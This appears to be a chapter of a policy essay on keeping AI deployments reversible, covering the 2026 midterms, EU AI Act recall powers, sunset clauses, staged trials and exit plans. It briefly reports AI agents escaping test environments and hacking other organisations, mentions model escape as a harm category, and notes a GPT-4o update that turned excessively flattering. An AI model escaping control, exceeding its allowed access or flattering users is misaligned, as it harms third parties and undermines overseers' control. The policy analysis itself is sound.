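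After that race the AI groups became cautious. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the November vote, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The only close race it spent heavily on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign and won the seat.

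Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that industry groups had done poorly while safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would therefore fear the industry less. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. These groups spend money to make politicians afraid to oppose them. They copied the method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and attacked a few opponents as a warning to the rest.

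The evidence on the safety groups is weaker than Hashim's summary suggests. Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. In such a landslide, a group's record depends mainly on how many Democrats it supported. Hashim himself thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests.

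Win rates are a poor guide to political strength, because a group can raise its own by giving to candidates who are bound to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

The industry may keep trying even after a bad year. Citation Needed, White's publication, puts the Leading the Future network's campaign spending at $37.6 million. If a broad restriction on AI cut OpenAI's value by 1%, its owners would lose $14 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in September. Spending $37.6 million to prevent that would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the restriction by about a quarter of a percentage point. With that much at stake, even a method that nearly always fails can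 be worth repeating, although Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The election gives some support to Barnett's rating of company influence as easier to reverse than public dependence. It showed a decline in the companies' influence over elections, but they still have lobbyists, and the new Congress may focus on things other than products already in use. Hashim expects it to pass a law requiring tests and approval before launch for the most powerful models, if President Trump will sign it. Such a law wouldn't take away anything people already use, so passing it would show little about whether Congress could withdraw a popular system.

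### Could debt protect AI from restriction?

If investors in AI have borrowed heavily to build data centres, restricting AI could hurt their lenders too. This may protect the investors even if politicians don't care about their donations.

Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of that. A restriction on AI then reduces demand for computing, and the data centre loses 30% of its value. The owners lose their entire $2 billion, and the data centre is worth $1 billion less than the debt. If the lenders are insurers, banks or pension funds, they may cut their lending to other businesses. That risk gives even a finance minister with no interest in AI a reason to oppose the restriction.

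The idea that governments would shield AI from restriction to protect the financial system is still only an argument. The nearest precedent is probably China's retreat from limits on video game spending after games companies lost billions in market value, but those losses fell on shareholders, which threatens the financial system less than unpaid loans would. The argument also applies only to broad restrictions, because a data centre can run another model if one is banned.

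Financial exposure can also give politicians a reason to restrict AI. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained the sale would leave Americans "holding the bag" if the AI bubble burst. Once millions of savers own AI shares, they could lose money from a ban, but also from a crash that earlier limits might have made smaller.

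### Do users vote to protect AI?

About half of employed Americans use AI at work at least occasionally, but hardly any of them seem to vote on it. In October a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote. Hashim and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% chose AI as "the most important problem facing the US today".

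These questions measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. They don't show whether people want to restrict it, and the headline figures combine heavy users with people who have never opened a chatbot. In Pew's survey on TikTok, users were far less likely than non-users to want a ban, which suggests that AI users would also be more protective. But AI could divide its users in a way that TikTok didn't. A programmer who works with an AI system all day may be unwilling to give it up and also afraid that it will take her job. She could reasonably support limits on replacing staff with AI but oppose limits on the tool itself.

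Users also had little to defend in 2026, because no major candidate was threatening to switch off their chatbots. Saccharin's users had not looked like a political force either until the FDA announced its ban, so polls taken before anyone proposes a withdrawal may be of very little use in predicting how users would react to one.

The industry has tried to show that it has popular support. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, says it has a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the nonprofit had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, roughly a dollar a name. Many of these people may sincerely like AI, but clicking on an advertisement takes far less commitment than campaigning for months, as GPT-4o's supporters did. If the donors stopped paying, the people on the list would probably do nothing on their own.

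### An experiment on irreversible dependence

Pierson's account suggests that dependence creates defenders. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested nearly the opposite idea, that people turn against AI when they learn that the state can no longer do without it. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, recruited online to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

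Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions, and saw a randomly chosen version of each. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with clear benefits. The other three listed the same benefits and added a warning. In the dependency warning, the state could come to rely too heavily on AI and lose its own human capacity. In the other two, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions or to see how it reached them.

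After each description, people rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger feeling of lost control.

| What people read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the state becomes dependent | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
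| Benefits, but decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Describing only AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Each of the three warnings lowered trust below the level for human officials. After reading a warning, 65.6% to 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

This looks like self-undermining feedback, because a government that relied more on AI would lose support for using it once people noticed. But the three warnings had almost the same effect, so irreversibility may not matter much in particular, and perhaps any paragraph about a serious drawback would have had that effect. The participants were also reading about an imagined state, and none of them stood to lose a payment if it stopped using AI. Someone who wishes the benefits office had never come to depend on AI could still be furious if a minister switched the system off and her money didn't arrive.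 The study is therefore better evidence about how voters would react to a new deployment than about whether they would support withdrawing an old one.

### Residents, parents and workers

People who live near data centres had the clearest victory of the midterms. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that developers lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the measures covered localities in nine states and included temporary halts and bans. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter. Technology shares fell after the election, and Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term halts could affect about 45% of planned new US data-centre capacity.

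Olson's reasoning explains this result well. A data centre's neighbours expect higher electricity bills, and they already share a town council and a local newspaper, which help them organise. The benefits are spread among AI users worldwide, none of whom would notice if the data centre were built in another county or not at all. Residents can therefore vote against it and keep using chatbots as before. Their success shows that voters will restrict the industry's growth, but it doesn't show that they would accept losing a service they already use.

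Parents and workers have had less effect on votes so far, but politicians have taken up their complaints. WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and on children's safety with chatbots. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign advertisements. The parents suing OpenAI thus have a political ally who expects to gain by helping them, while people attached to GPT-4o never found one.

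These opponents agree on less than the ballot results suggest. Irwin and colleagues write that the left of the Democratic Party wants to halt data-centre construction and protect workers, while business-friendly members prefer agreements that make developers compensate local communities. One party insider told them, "There is no plan." A parent who wants companion chatbots closed to teenagers and a worker who wants a tax on automation could easily compete for the same few weeks of a legislature's time.

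### How to recognise an organised user constituency

Suppliers and their investors are the strongest defenders of AI at present. They have money, lawyers and lobbyists, and they would fight for a product whether or not its users cared. Residents have beaten them in local votes, but a town can't withdraw a chatbot or a benefits system. Ordinary users are by far the largest of these groups but also the weakest, because most have not yet had a reason to organise.

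This leaves suppliers politically weaker than the defenders of Social Security or Medicaid, who could threaten politicians with the anger of beneficiaries. A regulator that acts against one AI product can expect a lawsuit and heavy lobbying, but not yet a voter backlash. That could change quickly if many people used the product every day and could not replace it.

The clearest sign that users had become a political force would probably be candidates running advertisements that accuse their opponents of taking people's AI away. In 2026 Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the Semafor report. An association funded by its members' subscriptions would also be evidence, especially if it opposed not only governments but also suppliers that withdrew products. The number of users wouldn't reveal such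 a change, and neither would a list of supporters that a supplier had paid for.

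## Can governments keep a deployment reversible in advance?

The British Post Office has wanted to drop Horizon for years and still has no other system to move to. A government can most easily avoid that position by preparing before rollout or soon afterwards, when few people depend on the system and the supplier still wants permission to expand. Early preparation makes a failure to foresee harm less damaging, because a government can keep a way out without predicting what will go wrong, though it doesn't resolve the Collingridge dilemma.

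### The EU's power to withdraw a model

When the US Commerce Department wanted to restrict Fable 5, it relied on export controls that may not have covered the case. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, avoids that problem by giving regulators explicit authority in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on.

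The Commission can first demand documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can then ask the supplier to comply with the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The supplier can instead offer binding commitments to reduce the risk. If the supplier ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a supplier that made a quarter of its sales in Europe, one such fine might cost less than leaving the European market, though few companies would want to defy a regulator so openly.

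National authorities have a similar power over finished AI systems, such as hiring tools. If a system threatens people's health, safety or rights and breaks the Act's rules, Article 79 lets an authority order its withdrawal or recall within 15 working days. Other countries then have three months to object, and Article 81 gives the Commission six months to settle the dispute. The Act defines withdrawing a system as stopping further supply, and recalling it as taking back or disabling what customers already have. An agency that already runs a faulty system would therefore lose it only in a recall. Neither order would delete copies of an open-weight model that people had downloaded.

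The Commission's first investigations may not test these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. But even a heavy fine wouldn't take a model away from users, so it wouldn't show whether the Commission would withdraw one that European firms rely on.

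### Anthropic's bill and slower harms

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". The company then drafted a bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft as setting a much higher bar than the EU does.

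| | EU AI Act, for models | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, with court review afterwards | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Kind of harm | Systemic risks, including to health, safety, rights or society | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Size of harm | Serious, with no set figure | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
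| Timing | Foreseeable | Foreseeable and imminent |

The draft would do little about harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an AI system underpays a million benefit claimants by $20 a week. The damage would pass $1 billion within a year, but a court couldn't block the model on that ground, because the harm has none of the three listed causes. For the same reason, a court couldn't block a model over lost skills, discrimination or emotional dependence. The draft leaves state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, which could still address some slow harms, but no other agency or official could suspend the model itself.

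Dependence on a model would also make the court less likely to block it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Users' losses would hardly matter for a model with ten thousand users, but they would be a strong legal argument for keeping one that a hundred million people rely on.

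In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the court's role. Cimino said that officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. The government would also keep its export controls. Mowshowitz replies that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some AI mistakes can't be undone. For catastrophic risks, Mowshowitz has the better argument. Barnett warns that there may be no reliable sign before a point of no return, so a government that has to prove imminent danger may get its proof too late.

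### Laws and permits that expire

A regulator with ample power still has to decide to use it, and politicians have reason to wait because they want to avoid blame. A sunset clause ends a law or permit on a set date unless somebody renews it, so an AI deployment whose permit has one ends if nobody acts. The supplier then needs a majority to renew the permit, and opponents can block renewal at the same veto points that would otherwise have protected the product.

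In practice, legislators renew most of what is set to expire. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by 1981 about 35 other US states had followed. These laws closed state agencies on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep them. The campaign group Common Cause reported in 1982 that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies, closed nearly one in five and changed about a third. Most of the rest carried on much as before. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience, found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

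Security agencies have been especially good at keeping temporary powers. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because its supporters couldn't find the votes to renew it. Its opponents didn't need to pass a repeal. An expiry date helps whichever side gains from inaction, so a government that wants to keep an AI deployment reversible should put the date on the deployment's permit and not on the safety rules. Suppliers will probably ask for permits that don't expire and safety rules that do.

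An expiry date hardly shifts the burden if a deadlock or a late report extends the permit. EU approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific assessment was late, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023, member states twice failed to reach the majority needed to renew or refuse the approval, and the Commission then renewed it for ten years.

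Repeated deadlines also have a political drawback. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax breaks, that they let politicians ask the same lobbyists for money each time a deadline approaches. An AI supplier whose permit expired every two years would have good reason to keep a large lobbying staff.

### What small trials miss

A review date doesn't help legislators much if they have learned nothing new about the system by then. Staged release produces evidence early by giving the system to a small group first and expanding access only if the results are good. It also limits how many people depend on the system while that evidence is being gathered.

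A small trial is poor at finding rare harms. If nobody among *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 3,000 people in which no one is harmed can't rule out a harm that affects one user in 1,000. Among 10 million users, such a harm would affect 10,000 people.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began to undo it three days later. The company had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and released it even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery would still have rated it highly.

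The most serious objection is that some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses the system. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If one employer in ten uses it, those applicants can still apply to the other nine, but if all ten use it, every employer rejects them. If the ten employers instead made independent mistakes at the same rate, they would all reject the same good applicant about once in ten trillion times. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers as a group can even hire worse people when they share an algorithm that is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

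A government could catch some harms that a scattered sample would miss by running a trial in a whole town, so that every local employer used the tool at once. But a six-month trial would still be too short to show harms that take years to appear, such as a profession forgetting how to do its job.

Someone also has to act on the results. Australian officials launched Robodebt nationally even though they already knew that averaging people's income usually gave the wrong debt.

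### Plans for getting out

An exit plan reduces what users lose when a system is withdrawn, either by improving the best substitute or by making it easier to switch to. Without such a plan, neither a recall power nor an expiry date would have given the Post Office a working till.

EU law already requires banks and insurers to plan how they would stop using some of the computer services they buy, which can include AI. Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to write, test and periodically review an exit plan for services that support critical functions. Article 30 requires the contract for these services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. Article 42 lets regulators, as a last resort, make firms suspend or end their use of a critical supplier's service. A separate EU law, the Data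 Act, gives cloud customers the right to move their data to a rival, and from January 2027 suppliers may not charge them for switching.

These rules are too new to have much of a record, and older cases are not very reassuring. The British bank TSB spent more than two years preparing to leave the computer platform of its former owner, Lloyds. In April 2018 it moved most of its roughly five million customers to a new system in one weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them couldn't get into their accounts online, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. TSB had a plan and a willing former supplier, but it hadn't tested the new system well enough and had left itself no easy way to return to the old one.

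Governments may also decline to use a plan that is ready. After the 2008 financial crisis, large banks had to plan how they could be wound down without a rescue. The Swiss authorities had such a plan when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, but they arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS instead because they feared that carrying out the plan would frighten markets. Ministers with an untried plan for switching off an AI system could easily make the same choice.

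Rehearsals make an exit plan more credible. An agency can switch its AI system off in one office for a week and count how many cases staff decide and how many they get wrong. These rehearsals are unpopular because they slow the work down for no visible reason. It also costs money to keep staff who can do the work without the AI, and their jobs look like the obvious ones to cut when budgets are tight. A second AI supplier is cheaper, but only helps with faults that its model doesn't share.

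### The case against easy withdrawal

All of these measures can delay or deprive people of something useful. Suppose an AI system would be worth $10 million a month if it works, so that a six-month trial costs $60 million in lost benefits. If the system turns out to be harmful, launching it everywhere would do $500 million of damage before the government removed it. With *p* as the chance that it is harmful, the trial is worth holding if

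$$p \times 500 > (1 - p) \times 60$$

which means that *p* has to be above about 11%. If the trial would catch the harm only half the time, the threshold rises to about 19%. Officials can rarely estimate *p* that closely, but a trial is plainly poor value for a tool that drafts routine emails, and good value for one that decides who gets paid.

Easy withdrawal can also discourage investment. Suppose an investor puts in $100 and wants to get back $110 on average. If there is a 10% chance that the government will withdraw the product and wipe out her investment, she needs about $122 when the product survives. Some useful products won't earn that much. But this concern is easy to overstate. Drug companies invest heavily even though regulators can withdraw their medicines, and an AI supplier that loses one product can usually reuse its data centres and much of its software. Unpredictable withdrawals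 probably do more damage than a known procedure would. Mowshowitz thinks the sudden action against Fable permanently harmed the reputation of American technology among allies.

The risk of abuse is the most serious of these objections. A government with a general power to switch off chatbots could switch off one that criticised the president. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Trump administration had in effect forced major AI models to shut down without public explanation. Governments elsewhere often cut off communications for political reasons. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

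A court hearing before any shutdown guards against officials abusing the power, but it is slow when the danger is urgent. A better compromise would be to let a regulator suspend a model at once and publish its reasons, with the suspension lapsing after 30 days unless a judge extended it. A malicious official could still silence a chatbot for 30 days during an election campaign. The supplier might also lose a month's income, but that loss is limited and a court could order compensation.

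### A benefits agency adopts an AI caseworker

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a month. Its 500 caseworkers each decide 200 a month and cost $60,000 a year. The agency wants an AI caseworker to take over 80% of the claims, and the legislature passes a law that allows this in stages.

| Months | What the AI caseworker does | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Assesses 5,000 random claims a month, while staff decide them without seeing its answers | Outside auditors publish both error rates |
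| 7–12 | Decides 20,000 claims a month | The permit ends in month 12 unless the legislature renews it |
| 13–36 | Decides up to 80,000 claims a month | The permit ends in month 36 unless the legislature renews it |

The first stage covers 30,000 claims, and since staff make every decision, no claimant loses money if the AI is wrong. Even if the AI never makes a particular grave mistake in this stage, such as cutting off a living claimant who is recorded as dead, the true rate of that mistake could still be one in 10,000. At 80,000 claims a month, that would be eight people a month, so the agency also needs an appeal line that a person answers.

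The law also sets a trigger for withdrawal. Each month the auditors re-decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims. If the AI caseworker wrongly refused or underpaid more than 3% of them, compared with 2% for human caseworkers, it may no longer refuse or reduce any claim but can still approve them. If it fails again the next month, it is automatically suspended from all claims work, so no minister has to make the decision or take the blame.

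A small sample makes the trigger unreliable. If the AI's true error rate were 4%, a sample of 2,000 would set off the trigger in about 99 months out of 100, while a sample of 200 would miss the problem in nearly one month out of three. The smaller sample would also set off false alarms in about one month out of nine if the AI were no worse than the staff, and repeated false alarms would create pressure to raise the limit. Even the larger sample could miss an error that affects a small group. If 1% of claimants have irregular earnings, a sample of 2,000 will include only about 20 of them, so the auditors should check extra claims from groups like this one.

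As a fallback, 100 caseworkers keep deciding the other 20,000 claims a month by hand. Another 150 move to other government jobs but come back for two weeks a year to stay in practice. If the law suspends the AI, these 250 people can decide 50,000 claims a month, half of those that come in. Suppose 30,000 of the monthly claims are new and the rest are changes to existing payments. Staff take the new claims first, because those people have no income from the agency yet, then 20,000 of the changes. The other 50,000 people a month wait, and the law requires the agency to keep paying them at their previous rate, which will be too much for some and too little for others. After six months 300,000 changes would be waiting, so the agency has about that long to hire more staff or find a safer system.

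The 100 permanent caseworkers cost $6 million a year, a fifth of what the agency used to spend on all 500. A finance minister will notice this expense, particularly after two years without problems, so the law should set a minimum number of staff. The budget also shouldn't count any savings from the AI before the first renewal, because promised savings helped to keep Robodebt going.

A later legislature could repeal any of this or stop paying for it. To make that harder to do quietly, the agency switches the AI off in one region for a week each year and publishes how many claims the staff decided. If the region falls far behind, the fallback has decayed, and legislators find out while the AI is still working and there is time to train people.
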